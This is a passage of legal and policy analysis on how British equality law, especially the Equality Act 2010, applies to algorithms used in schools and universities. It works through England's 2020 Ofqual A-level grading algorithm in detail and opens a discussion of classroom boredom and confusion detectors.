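The protected characteristic of gender reassignment covers anyone who proposes to undergo, is undergoing or has undergone any part of a process to reassign their sex by changing "physiological or other attributes". The process need not be medical. In *Taylor v Jaguar Land Rover* (2020), an employment tribunal held that the definition covered an engineer who identified as gender-fluid, but that decision does not bind other courts. Baker and Hawn's statement that Britain protects gender identity is nearly correct, although the Act doesn't use that phrase and little case law supports its protection of non-binary students.

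### Which characteristics protect pupils and students

Of the nine characteristics that the Equality Act protects, seven apply to school pupils and eight to students at colleges and universities. Section 84 excludes age and marriage or civil partnership from the chapter on schools. The Act's explanatory notes say that this carries over the earlier law, and give the example that a school can organise a trip for one year group and not for the others. Section 90, which governs further and higher education, excludes only marriage and civil partnership.

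The exception for age covers all school pupils, even those over 18, according to government guidance reported by The Key, an advice service for school leaders. So a 19-year-old who retakes mathematics in a school's sixth form has no age discrimination claim if the school's software works badly for older students, but one who uses the same software at a further education college might.

The education chapters also exempt the content of the curriculum, but they cover the way a school teaches it. A pupil can complain if a reading program marks girls down, but not that the novels in it are sexist. Software that picks different exercises for different pupils could count as either content or teaching, and no court appears to have decided which.

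### Direct discrimination without a motive

Under section 13, a school cannot justify direct discrimination unless it is based on age. It may treat disabled pupils more favourably than others, as in the United States.

Intent matters less in British discrimination law than in American law. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated by sex because the pension age was different for men and women.

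Kizilcec and Lee take the view that using race as an input to an algorithm is not disparate treatment unless somebody meant to discriminate. That would therefore be bad advice for a British school. If a model lowers a pupil's predicted grade because of the pupil's recorded race, and the school acts on the prediction, an innocent motive is no defence. The law treats a perfect proxy like the characteristic itself, as *James* shows. Most proxies, such as postcodes, are imperfect, so a pupil who objects to a model that uses them would normally have to rely on the rules about indirect discrimination.

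### Indirect discrimination by a tutoring program

A pupil who loses her place in a tutoring program after missing several days for a religious holiday may have a claim under section 19 of the Equality Act in Britain, but she can't rely on Title VI in the United States.

Suppose a secondary school puts 200 pupils on an advanced mathematics course that runs on tutoring software. The software drops anyone who misses more than four days' exercises in half a term. Twenty of the pupils are Jewish, and twelve of them keep all the autumn festivals, which can take up seven school days in September and October. Their families don't use computers on those days, so they can't do the exercises at home. All twelve lose their places, as do 18 of the other 180 pupils. So 40% of the Jewish pupils stay on the course, compared with 90% of everyone else, an impact ratio of 0.44.

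The claim starts with a "provision, criterion or practice" that the school applies to everybody. The four-day limit is a criterion. Nobody may be able to state the rule a machine-learning model uses, but a pupil could probably point to the school's practice of acting on the model's output. The claim is against the school, even if a company wrote the software and chose the limit, because the school applies the rule to its pupils.

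The rule must then put people who share the characteristic at a "particular disadvantage" compared with people who don't. The fair comparison is among the 200 pupils on the course, since the limit applies only to them. The Act sets no fixed threshold like the 0.8 that the auditor of the 1,000-student college course used, and it doesn't require statistics. The rule need not disadvantage every member of the group, so the claim would not fail just because eight of the Jewish pupils kept their places. The Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants also don't have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group, which helps them when the rule is inside a neural network.

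A pupil who sues must also have suffered the disadvantage herself. A Jewish pupil who lost her place because she played truant for a week in November could not use the festival figures. Since January 2024, some people outside the group can also claim under section 19A. If a pupil who isn't Jewish keeps the festivals with her Jewish stepfather and loses her place, she suffers "substantively the same disadvantage" and can claim. The rule must still disadvantage a listed group, so section 19A doesn't help when a program fails only rural pupils.

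The school can defend the rule by showing that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". It might argue that pupils who miss a week can't follow the next unit. Helping pupils keep up is a legitimate aim, but the school has to prove that the limit serves it, that no less harmful rule would work as well, and that the benefit justifies the harm. It would struggle to do so, because schools in England already record absence for religious observance under a separate attendance code. The software could therefore leave those days out of the count and give the pupils time to catch up. Saving money is not enough by itself to justify a discriminatory rule. A vendor's figure for overall accuracy wouldn't help much either, because the school has to justify the disadvantage to this group.

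The High Court followed the same steps in *G v St Gregory's Catholic Science College* (2011). The school banned boys from wearing cornrows because it associated the style with gangs. An 11-year-old boy of African-Caribbean descent, whose family had a tradition of not cutting boys' hair, challenged the ban. The judge accepted that the school had good reason to worry about gangs, but held that a ban without exceptions was unjustified indirect race discrimination. The ban particularly disadvantaged boys for whom cornrows were a family and cultural tradition, and this was sufficient even though many Black boys had short hair and could follow the rule without difficulty.

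Section 19 does not cover pregnancy and maternity, although a pregnant pupil could argue that a rule disadvantages girls. The Act allows disabled pupils two further claims, and neither requires group statistics. Under section 15, a school discriminates if it treats a pupil unfavourably because of "something arising in consequence of" her disability and can't justify it. If software holds back a dyslexic pupil because she answers slowly, her slowness arises from her dyslexia. The school has a defence if it did not know about the dyslexia and could not reasonably have known. Section 20 adds a duty to make reasonable adjustments, such as switching off the timer.

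Universities need not adjust a genuine "competence standard", which is a test of whether a student has the ability that a course requires. This exception is narrower than universities had assumed. In *University of Bristol v Abrahart* (2024), the High Court held that Bristol should have adjusted the oral assessments of a physics student with severe social anxiety. The university needed to assess whether she understood her experiments, and it could have done so in other ways. The same reasoning would apply to a timed quiz on a computer unless speed is part of what the course is meant to teach.

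A pupil or student with one of these claims can sue without showing that anyone meant to discriminate, whereas *Sandoval* rules out such suits for race discrimination under Title VI. British courts can also award damages for injured feelings, but when indirect discrimination was unintentional, they must consider other remedies first. The specialist tribunals that hear disability claims against schools can order an apology or a change of policy but cannot award money.

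### What a public body must do before it adopts an algorithm

Those claims all arise after the software has harmed someone, but section 149, the public sector equality duty, applies earlier. It requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, to advance equality of opportunity between people who share a protected characteristic and people who don't, and to foster good relations between them. State schools, colleges and universities must comply. The duty again excludes age when a school is dealing with its pupils.

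The courts have held that due regard requires a public body to consider equality before it makes a decision. The body must have enough information to do this properly and must keep the matter under review, and it can't delegate the duty to a contractor. It may still adopt a policy that disadvantages some group, provided that it has considered that disadvantage and the policy is otherwise lawful.

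The leading case on algorithms, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), is about policing. South Wales Police tried out a system that scanned faces in crowds and compared them with a watchlist, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged it. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the equality duty because it had never checked, itself or through an independent expert, whether the software was biased by race or sex. Bridges did not have to prove bias, and the court had no clear evidence of it. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons, which the judges understood, but they held that this did not relieve the police of their own duty.

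If the same reasoning holds for education, a college that buys a program to predict which students will fail should ask the vendor how the error rates differ by race, sex and disability. If the vendor won't say, the college should test the program on its own records. The duty depends on the circumstances, so a primary school choosing a spelling game has much less to do than a university that wants to automate admissions. The duty is British law's closest equivalent to an audit requirement, and it covers more attributes than the American regulation on sex bias in tests that schools use for guidance.

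Scottish and Welsh public bodies must assess how new policies are likely to affect equality. English public bodies need not write a formal impact assessment, but they must publish information every year to show that they are complying with the public sector equality duty, and set equality objectives at least every four years.

Section 149 is hard for students to enforce. A student can't claim damages for a breach and has to ask a court to review the decision, which is slow and expensive. Even if the court finds a breach, it may let the decision stand. In *R (Hurley and Moore) v Secretary of State for Business, Innovation and Skills* (2012), two sixth-formers challenged the government's decision to raise the cap on university fees in England to £9,000. The High Court agreed that ministers had not given enough attention to the equality duties then in force, which section 149 has since replaced,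 but it left the fees in place.

The duty also covers only protected characteristics, a limit that matters more for the choice of groups. The college whose model missed three in five of the failing rural students could have checked it carefully for race, sex and disability, recorded its checks, and complied with section 149 without noticing that the model was missing those students.

The government may change how the duty works. On 29 October 2026 it published its response to a consultation on equality law. According to the Office for Equality and Opportunity's *Equality law call for evidence* (2026), the government remains committed to the duty and is considering how to make public bodies' compliance more "effective, proportionate and consistent", an aim broad enough to cover many different changes.

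### The meaning of "sex" since 2025

On 16 April 2025, the UK Supreme Court held unanimously in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex. The case arose from a 2018 Scottish law meant to put more women on the boards of public bodies. Official guidance on the law counted transgender women as women if they held a gender recognition certificate, a document that changes a person's legal sex for many purposes. The campaign group For Women Scotland argued that transgender women with a certificate were not women under the Equality Act.

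The justices reasoned mainly that the Act would be incoherent if a certificate changed a person's sex under it. The Act's provisions on pregnancy protect a "woman", so a transgender man with a certificate who became pregnant would lose that protection. Shops, hospitals and clubs would also have to treat two transgender women differently if only one had a certificate, a confidential document that these organisations had no right to see. The Court stressed that transgender people are still protected under the attribute of gender reassignment. They can also claim sex discrimination if somebody treats them worse because of the sex they appear to be.

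The ruling matters less in schools than in universities. Only adults can obtain a gender recognition certificate, so a transgender pupil's sex under the Act was already their biological sex. The ruling also matters to auditors, because a "gender" field that students fill in themselves may not record sex as the Act now defines it.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) then rewrote its code of practice for service providers. The government laid the EHRC's *Equality Act 2010 draft Code of Practice* (2026) before Parliament on 21 May 2026, and it came into force in August without a debate. According to Scottish Legal News' *EHRC code on single-sex spaces comes into force across Britain*, the code says that only people of the same biological sex should use single-sex toilets and changing rooms. It advises transgender people to use the facilities for their biological sex or gender-neutral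 ones. It also warns that forcing a transgender person to use facilities for their biological sex could be discrimination in some circumstances. Trans rights groups called the code unworkable, while Maya Forstater of the campaign group Sex Matters said the law was clear and the code practical.

The code covers services, public functions and associations. It does not cover teaching, but it does apply to services that a university provides to the public, such as a swimming pool. Its future is uncertain because two transgender women and a support service for women who have experienced sexual violence are challenging it in court. Good Law Project, a campaign group that supports the case, described the challenge in a November announcement, *Forced to live my life in fear* (2026).

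The highest courts in both countries have interpreted "sex" as biological sex. The British ruling applies to the whole Equality Act, while the American ruling concerned Title IX in a case about school sports. If a British university's staff or software treat a student worse for being transgender, she can rely on a separate listed characteristic, but an American student has to argue that the treatment counts as sex discrimination.

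### Poverty and the socio-economic duty

Poverty and social class are not among the nine characteristics, but the Act's first section addresses them. When certain public bodies make "decisions of a strategic nature", they must have due regard to the desirability of reducing "inequalities of outcome which result from socio-economic disadvantage" (quoted in Isaac and Lopez, 2023, *The socio-economic duty in action*).

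Parliament passed the socio-economic duty in the last weeks of a Labour government. The next government announced in November 2010 that it would scrap the duty, but it never repealed the section and just didn't bring it into force. Scotland brought it into force in April 2018 and Wales in March 2021. It was still not in force in England in October 2026, according to *Labour has a chance to make the socio-economic duty mean something* (Firth, 2026).

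The government plans to bring the duty into force. In September 2026 it set up a Class Unit and made the duty one of its early priorities. The announcement, the Office for Equality and Opportunity's *Time to end class squeamishness* (2026), calls the duty "a new power", although it has been on the statute book for sixteen years. The consultation response of 29 October again promised to commence the duty but gave no date.

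Firth's best example of the duty's effect is Merseyside Fire and Rescue Service, which adopted it voluntarily in 2021. The service had required applicants to have a driving licence, but noticed that poorer people were less likely to have one. It dropped the requirement and offered bursaries for driving licences to successful applicants from 20 deprived areas. Firth credits the change with 195 extra applications in 2022, 48% of them from the most deprived tenth of areas. Much of Merseyside falls into that tenth, so the percentage is less striking than it looks, and the figures don't show how many of the applicants got jobs. Poorer applicants could not have sued over the requirement, but the service still reasoned just as a court would under section 19. It identified a neutral rule that put a group at a disadvantage and found a less harmful alternative.

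The duty gives poorer pupils no right to sue either. It binds ministers, councils and similar bodies, but not individual schools. A Scottish council that chose one tutoring program for all its schools might well be making a strategic decision, and it would then have to consider evidence like Dang and colleagues' finding that their models' predictions were worse for pupils on free school meals.

### Two characteristics at once

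Section 14 of the Act, which no government has brought into force, would prohibit direct discrimination because of a combination of two protected characteristics. It would protect a Black woman whom an employer treats worse than it would treat a Black man or a white woman. A claim could combine no more than two characteristics, the same limit that the American court chose in *Judge v. Marsh*, and could not include marriage or pregnancy.

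Labour said that it would commence section 14, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft reported, when the consultation opened in 2025, that the government had confirmed this intention. The next steps that the government listed in October 2026 included guidance "explaining how the law protects against combined discrimination", but the only provision it promised to commence was the socio-economic duty. Section 14 may still be commenced, but claimants cannot yet rely on it.

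A woman can claim both race and sex discrimination. In *Bahl v Law Society* (2004), the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that a tribunal must make separate findings on each claim, so a claimant may lose both if only the combination of race and sex explains her treatment. The law on indirect discrimination has proved more flexible. Tilern DeBique, a soldier from St Vincent and a single mother, had to be available for duty at all hours, and immigration rules prevented her from bringing over her half-sister to look after her child. In *Ministry of Defence v DeBique* (2009), an appeal tribunal accepted that the two rules together put her at a disadvantage, based on sex and national origin, that British soldiers and male soldiers would not usually face.

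Section 19 and the reasoning in *DeBique* matter more for software than section 14 does. When a tutoring program recommends fewer Black girls than other pupils, as in the American example, probably nobody has treated the girls worse because of their race and sex. Section 14 covers only direct discrimination, so bringing it into force would seldom help them. They would have a better chance under section 19.

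The government has also promised an Equality (Race and Disability) Bill, and announced a draft in the King's Speech of July 2024. Its main purpose is equal pay for ethnic minority and disabled workers, although Labour's manifesto also mentioned stronger protection against "dual discrimination". Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (2026) noted in May that ministers had not introduced the bill to Parliament. A month later, a group of charities urged ministers to bring the draft forward, in a letter from the disability charity Scope (2026). The government consulted on equal pay in July but appears not to have published the bill by early December. If the bill passes, it will probably do more for school staff than for pupils.

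### Northern Ireland

The Equality Act mostly doesn't extend to Northern Ireland, which has a separate law for each attribute or pair of attributes, much as Britain did before 2010. Neither *For Women Scotland* nor the EHRC's code settles what "sex" means there, and Scottish Legal News reported in August 2026 that Northern Ireland was still considering the ruling's implications.

Northern Ireland's most distinctive antidiscrimination law is the Fair Employment and Treatment (Northern Ireland) Order 1998, which forbids discrimination because of religious belief or political opinion. It covers both because Catholics there have long tended to be Irish nationalists, and Protestants British unionists. The order applies to employment, services, and further and higher education, but its education provisions don't extend to school pupils. It doesn't protect opinions that approve of violence for political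 ends connected with Northern Ireland.

In Great Britain, the law protects a student's political views only if they amount to a philosophical belief, and support for a party normally doesn't. A university in Belfast, where the law protects political opinion, would have reason to check whether software that screens applicants' essays produces a gap between applicants with different political opinions. A university in Leeds could ignore that gap. It could arise even if the software didn't detect anyone's politics, because the name of a school or a sport can indicate which community an applicant comes from.

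Northern Ireland also has its own version of the public sector equality duty, in section 75 of the Northern Ireland Act 1998. Public authorities must have due regard to equality of opportunity between people of different religious belief, political opinion, racial group, age, marital status or sexual orientation, between men and women, between disabled and non-disabled people, and between people with and without dependants. The last of these categories covers students who care for a child or a parent, and has no equivalent in the British Act.

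### Kizilcec and Lee's list against the law

Kizilcec and Lee cite Britain's Government Equalities Office for their list of ten attributes. The table shows whether federal education law in the United States and the Equality Act in Great Britain protect each of these ten and four others.

| Attribute | On Kizilcec and Lee's list | US federal education law | Equality Act: school pupils | Equality Act: college and university students |
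|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, color | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes, as "physical or mental ability" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Nationality | Yes | Only as national origin | Yes, under race | Yes, under race |
| Citizenship | Yes | No | Yes, under race | Yes, under race |
| Age | Yes | Yes, with wide exceptions | No | Yes |
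| Veteran status | Yes | Not in general | No | No |
| Genetic information | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sexual orientation | No | Unsettled | Yes | Yes |
| Gender reassignment | No | Unsettled | Yes | Yes |
| Pregnancy and maternity | No | Yes, under Title IX regulations | Yes, except for indirect discrimination | Yes, except for indirect discrimination |
| Marriage and civil partnership | No | Not in general | No | No |

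The list matches neither country's law. An auditor who used it in a British school would compare pupils by three attributes that British law doesn't protect in schools (age, veteran status and genetic information) and would overlook three that it does (sexual orientation, gender reassignment, and pregnancy and maternity). Kizilcec and Lee cite a British source, which is odd for veteran status and genetic information because these come from American law. They write that the protected groups "include" those on the list, which allows for omissions but not for attributes that the law doesn't protect.

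"Physical or mental ability" is also looser than "disability", which the law in both countries defines by an impairment and its effects. A pupil who learns slowly but has no impairment is at one end of the range of mental ability but is not legally disabled.

Even a correct list of protected attributes would be hard to use in an English school. The national school census records each pupil's sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs and eligibility for free meals, but not religion or sexual orientation. The government added nationality and country of birth in 2016 and dropped them in 2018, after campaigners objected that the Home Office could use the answers to enforce immigration law. An auditor who relies on these records can't compare pupils by religion, although the Equality Act protects it. The auditor can easily compare them by first language and eligibility for free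 meals, which the Act doesn't list.

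## England's 2020 exam grading algorithm

In the summer of 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, checked a grading algorithm for bias by sex, ethnicity, special educational needs, first language and poverty. First language and poverty are not on the Equality Act's list of protected characteristics. Ofqual found almost no bias, but the government dropped the algorithm four days after students received their results. Many complaints were about able students at schools with weak past results, a group Ofqual had not included in its comparisons.

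### How the model set a grade

Most English university applicants take A-levels at 18, usually in three subjects, with grades from A* down to E. When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the government cancelled the exams and told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual asked every school to rank its students in each subject and to give the grade each student would most likely have achieved.

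The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A and A* grades from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the technical report it published on results day. Some schools also graded more generously than others. Research suggested that teachers rank students more reliably than they grade them, so Ofqual used the rankings and, for larger classes, ignored the grades.

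For a larger class, the model started from the school's results in that subject over up to three years. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse than their predecessors in their GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. The formula for each grade was

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or better. The predicted share for this year's class, if they performed like students nationally with the same GCSE results, is q, and p is the same prediction for the past students. The weight r is the proportion of students with GCSE records in the past or present group, whichever is lower. The exam boards then went down the teachers' ranking and awarded grades in the proportions given by P. Finally, they adjusted the cut-offs between grades nationally so that the totals in each subject were close to those predicted.

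Ofqual considered the statistics too unreliable for small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of students entered in 2020 and the school's total past entry, an average closer to the smaller number. Below 5, students received their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the model combined the teachers' grades with its own prediction, and above 15 it used only the prediction. If a school had three years of results and its class size had stayed the same, students in a class of three received their teachers' grades, while in a class of ten those grades had no effect.

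### A class of 20

Suppose a school has entered 60 students for an A-level subject over three years, and none got above a B. Their GCSE results were all slightly below the middle for A-level students, in the sixth decile from the top. This year the school has 20 students in the subject. Nineteen have GCSE results like those of the past students, but one has results in the top decile nationally. Her teachers rank her first and expect her to get an A*.

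The predictions below come from an example table in Ofqual's report, in which 36% of students in the top tenth got an A* and 79% got at least an A. Every student has GCSE records, so r is 1.

| Grade or better | Past results (c) | Predicted, past students (p) | Predicted, this class (q) | Model's share (P) | Students out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0 |
| A | 0% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 3.7% | 1 |
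| B | 15% | 16.7% | 20.6% | 18.9% | 4 |
| C | 45% | 45.8% | 48.5% | 47.7% | 10 |
| D | 80% | 78.5% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 16 |

Each student is 5% of the class, so 1.8% rounds down to no A* and 3.7% rounds up to one A. The top student gets the A. Her GCSE results did help her, but they made up only a twentieth of the prediction for the class. The student ranked second had ordinary GCSEs and has improved a great deal since. Her teachers expect an A, but she gets a B because the class has only one A. (The national adjustment of cut-offs could rescue a student just below a boundary, but these two are some way short.)

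If a tenth of the school's past students had got an A*, and this year's class had similar GCSE results to theirs, the model would have awarded two A*s, one of them to the top student. She would also have got an A* if her school's classes in the subject had never had more than three students, because she would then have received the grade her teachers gave her.

### Which schools gained

The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Of the lowered grades, most fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. Results were still better than in 2019. The table shows the percentage of grades at A or A* by type of school, using figures from Ofqual's report.

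| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private (independent) | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, outside council control) | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |
| Other | 24.4 | 28.0 | +3.6 |

Private schools' share of top grades rose the most in percentage points, but it started from the highest base. Relative to 2019, their share grew by 11% and that of comprehensives by 10%, so the gap between the two looks less serious than the headlines suggested. Colleges had more reason to complain, because their share grew by only 1.5%.

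Small classes explain part of the pattern, because schools could use teachers' grades alone for them. *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm*, from Monckton Chambers, a barristers' chambers involved in a legal challenge, describes this exemption as a boost to private schools at the expense of state school students in large classes. The effect differed by subject. In Latin, where 72% of schools had classes small enough for the exemption, the share of A and A* grades was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction, compared with 0.5 points in psychology, where only 8% of schools had such classes.

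Ofqual had expected small classes to receive generous grades. It considered marking larger classes down to compensate, but decided against it because students in those classes would then have lost grades outright. Students in larger classes still had to compete for university places with more generously graded students from small classes.

### The groups that Ofqual checked

Before using the model to award grades, Ofqual ran it on 2019 data and compared its predictions with students' actual exam results in five GCSE subjects and three A-level subjects. It then checked whether the errors were related to the proportion of a school's pupils who were girls, had special educational needs, spoke English as an additional language, received free school meals, lived in deprived neighbourhoods, or belonged to particular ethnic groups. It also examined combinations of ethnicity and sex, and of ethnicity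 and free school meals, but did not combine all three because the groups would have been too small.

The effects were very small. The largest was in GCSE history, where the model would be expected to overpredict passes at grade 4 by 1.6 points for a school with 10 percentage points more white pupils on free school meals. Ofqual's *Equalities impact assessment appeals consultation* (June 2020) describes a related analysis of whether year-to-year changes in a school's intake affected its results.

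The 2019 test was poorly suited to detecting an error in the grade of the top student in the class of 20. It measured A-level results only at two thresholds, A and C, so a drop from A* to A would not have affected the result. Even a drop from A to B would have been hard to detect, because Ofqual compared schools by their make-up. An error against one school's outlier could be offset by a slightly generous prediction for a similar school that had no outlier that year.

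Once the 2020 grades were ready, Ofqual compared individual students' results with those of 2018 and 2019. It used 471,229 A-level entries from 2,547 schools and colleges, and took students' characteristics from exam records and the National Pupil Database. The analysis covered 30 subjects but left out mathematics, the largest subject, because its syllabus had changed too recently.

Between 2019 and 2020, the share of top grades rose from 16.4% to 17.7% for Black students and from 24.7% to 25.5% for white students. It rose by about the same amount for students from the poorest third of neighbourhoods (20.0% to 21.0%) as for those from the richest third (27.6% to 28.3%). For students on free school meals, whose GCSEs were slightly weaker than those of the previous year's group, it fell from 18.1% to 18.0%, while for others it rose from 24.2% to 25.1%. Ofqual concluded that there was "no evidence"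 of bias.

This conclusion is reasonable if bias means a departure from the usual pattern. Ofqual said it did not intend the process to narrow existing gaps between groups, so a model that reproduced the 2019 gaps passed.

The comparison with teachers' grades was more mixed. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the drop from teachers' grades was larger for better-off students at A and A*, and larger for poorer students at lower grades. This is why Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* (2020) could report that students from poorer backgrounds had the greatest drop in grades from A* to C.

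Ofqual's closest analysis of the disputed group, able students at schools with weak past results, divided students by GCSE results and neighbourhood deprivation. Ofqual chose this division because research had suggested that teachers might underpredict the grades of able students from poor backgrounds. It found only small fluctuations. But many able students from poor neighbourhoods attend schools with good results, and the model would not be expected to lower their grades.

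### High achievers at historically low-attaining schools

Critics had identified the group by 12 August, the day before students got their grades. Halfon (2020), who chaired the House of Commons Education Committee, wrote that day that the committee had heard concerns about "high achievers in historically low-performing schools". He gave the example of an outstanding pupil predicted three A*s whose grades might be lowered because of earlier cohorts' results.

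Ofqual knew of the problem too. Its appeals guidance of 6 August, quoted in *A-Levels 2020* (2020) by the higher education think tank HEPI, said that a school might appeal if the model had affected "unusually high or low ability students" who fell outside the school's recent pattern of results. HEPI warned that most schools might find this standard too hard to meet. Parallel Parliament's *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020) records the MP David Johnston telling the Commons in September that Ofqual had foreseen both the problem for outlying students and the advantage for small classes.

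In Dickens's *From all Bs to Es the pupils leading the A level results*, one of the students who took legal action put the complaint this way: "If you don't go to a successful school you don't deserve to succeed either."

### The legal challenges

The Equality Act does not protect people on the basis of which school they attend, so lawyers had to find other arguments. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, a student at a comprehensive in Ealing, sent Ofqual a letter before action on 14 August. *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* (2020), published by Cornerstone Barristers, the chambers of one of his lawyers, reports that they argued the algorithm exceeded Ofqual's legal powers, breached data protection law, discriminated unlawfully and involved procedural errors. Good Law Project supported a separate group of students whose grades were at least two below those their teachers had given, including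 one who went from BBB to EEE. Landmark Chambers' *A level results system systemic judicial review brought by Good Law Project* lists procedural unfairness and irrationality among their grounds, along with their objection that they could not appeal on the basis of their true ability.

The Greater Manchester Combined Authority's *GMCA letter to Ofqual, 17 August 2020* (2020) shows how awkwardly the complaint fitted discrimination law. The authority argued that the model indirectly discriminated by race because it hurt large colleges, which have more students from ethnic minorities. This turned a complaint about a college's size and history into one about a protected attribute. A fall in the share of top grades at a local college supported the authority's case, but it also complained that 39% of the college's students had lost grades, which is close to the national rate at which grades were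 lowered. Ofqual's figures for Black students would also have weakened the case. For poverty, the authority argued instead that Ofqual's failure to correct the unfairness was irrational.

It also relied on Ofqual's statutory objectives, which include ensuring that qualifications give "a reliable indication of knowledge, skills and understanding". This argument fits the top student in the class of 20 much better, because it doesn't depend on membership of a protected group and her grade was based partly on other students' results from earlier years.

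Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) defended the grades by saying that every one was based on teachers' judgements, "either wholly, or in combination with the statistics". In a large class, though, the only teacher judgement that affected grades was the ranking of students. Data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone. In a statement carried by Computer Weekly, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, relayed Ofqual's answer that the model involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Potential data protection challenges to A level results* that this answer appeared to contradict Ofqual's own privacy assessment.

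No court ruled on whether the model was lawful. On 17 August, the government abandoned the model's grades, less than a day before Parfitt-Ford's lawyers planned to file his claim. According to a later ICO notice, the government acknowledged "significant inconsistencies". Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021) attributes the decision to a lack of public confidence. Students received the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's.

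Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, apologised but defended the principle of moderating teachers' grades. In *Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual*, he told the Education Committee that regulators across the United Kingdom had planned to do this, and that relying on teachers' grades alone might have made socio-economic disadvantage worse. Ofqual's later research gives him some support. According to FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), which reproduces Ofqual's summary, the model's grades would have kept the usual relationship between students' characteristics and results more closely than the teachers' grades did.

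Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* reports that average grades under teachers' assessment rose most at schools with weaker past results. Ofqual thinks this was probably because their students had more room to move up. Some may also have been strong students whose grades the model would have held down, but nobody sat the exams, so the results can't separate deserved grades from generous ones.

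### Whether Ofqual could have named the group in advance

With the data it already had in the spring of 2020, Ofqual could have defined the group as students with GCSE results in the top tenth who took a subject at a school where nobody had recently got an A*. It could then have run the model on 2019 data and compared the A*s predicted for these students with the A*s they earned. The group would have been large enough, because Ofqual's example table contains about 15,400 students in the top tenth for a single subject, and even 2% of them would have been around 300.

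The definition would have had to use GCSE results rather than final grades. If Ofqual had selected students who actually got an A* at such schools, it would have picked only cases in which the school's history predicted the grade poorly, and almost any model based on that history would have failed.

Before it settled on the model, Ofqual did look at another group that no equality law mentions, students at improving schools. It considered projecting schools' recent trends forward, but found that only 0.8% of schools had GCSE results that beat the national change in both 2015 and 2016, and decided that trends were too unstable to use. So Ofqual was able to investigate an unlisted group when the model's design gave it a reason to, and basing grades on a school's past results gave it an equally obvious reason to investigate outliers.

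Drawing the group's boundaries would have been harder. A school with one A* in three years is hardly different from a school with none, and a school can be weak in physics and strong in art. Ofqual would have had to pick a cut-off, and a different one might have changed the result, which is a reason to record the choice before running the audit. The definition would also have missed the student ranked second in the class of 20. Her GCSEs were ordinary, and the only evidence of her improvement was her teachers' judgement, which the model did not use.

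After a bad result, Ofqual would have had time to act, for instance by asking exam boards to review these students' grades before releasing them, instead of leaving schools to appeal afterwards. Reviews would probably have led to more high grades, which the government had asked Ofqual to avoid, but with only a few hundred students per subject, the increase would have been small.

Ofqual's *Equalities analysis* (2025) still compares students by personal characteristics and socio-economic status. This makes more sense now than it did in 2020, because students sit exams again and their school's past results no longer limit their grades.

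## Urban, suburban and rural students: a detector of boredom and confusion

Ofqual never checked the group at the centre of the complaints. Some years earlier, the American researchers Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Population validity for educational data mining models*, built software that infers from a pupil's actions in a mathematics program whether she is bored, confused, frustrated or concentrating. They found that it worked poorly for rural students, a group that no antidiscrimination statute lists. When they trained it in one kind of place and tested it in another, it did little better than guessing.

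### How a program learns to detect boredom

The pupils were using ASSISTments, a free website for mathematics lessons and homework. Teachers assign problems on it, and pupils learn immediately whether an answer is right. They can ask for hints, and the site can break a problem into steps if they get it wrong. Botelho, Baker and Heffernan, who later worked with the same classroom observations, report in *Improving Sensor-Free Affect Detection Using Deep Learning* that more than 40,000 students used the site in the 2015–16 school year.

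A good tutor notices when a pupil is bored or confused and changes approach. Software could detect boredom and confusion with cameras or skin sensors, but few schools could afford to put them in every classroom, and many parents would object. ASSISTments already keeps a log of answers, hints and pauses, so the researchers tried to detect these states from the log alone.

Observers in classrooms collected the examples used to train the detectors. A trained observer watches one pupil for up to 20 seconds, records whether the pupil looks bored, confused, frustrated or absorbed in the work, and moves on to the next pupil in a fixed order. If the observer can't tell, or sees some other emotion, they enter a separate code. Nasiar and colleagues used the same method for the detectors they tested on pupils' descriptions of themselves.

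The researchers then matched each observation with the log of what the pupil was doing at the time. They turned each short clip of the log into a row of numbers, such as how many hints the pupil took and how long she spent on a problem, and added the observer's label. A learning algorithm searched the rows for patterns that went with each label. For example, a long pause followed by a string of hints might go with confusion. This produced a separate detector for each of the four states, which the researchers tested on pupils whose data they had not used for training.

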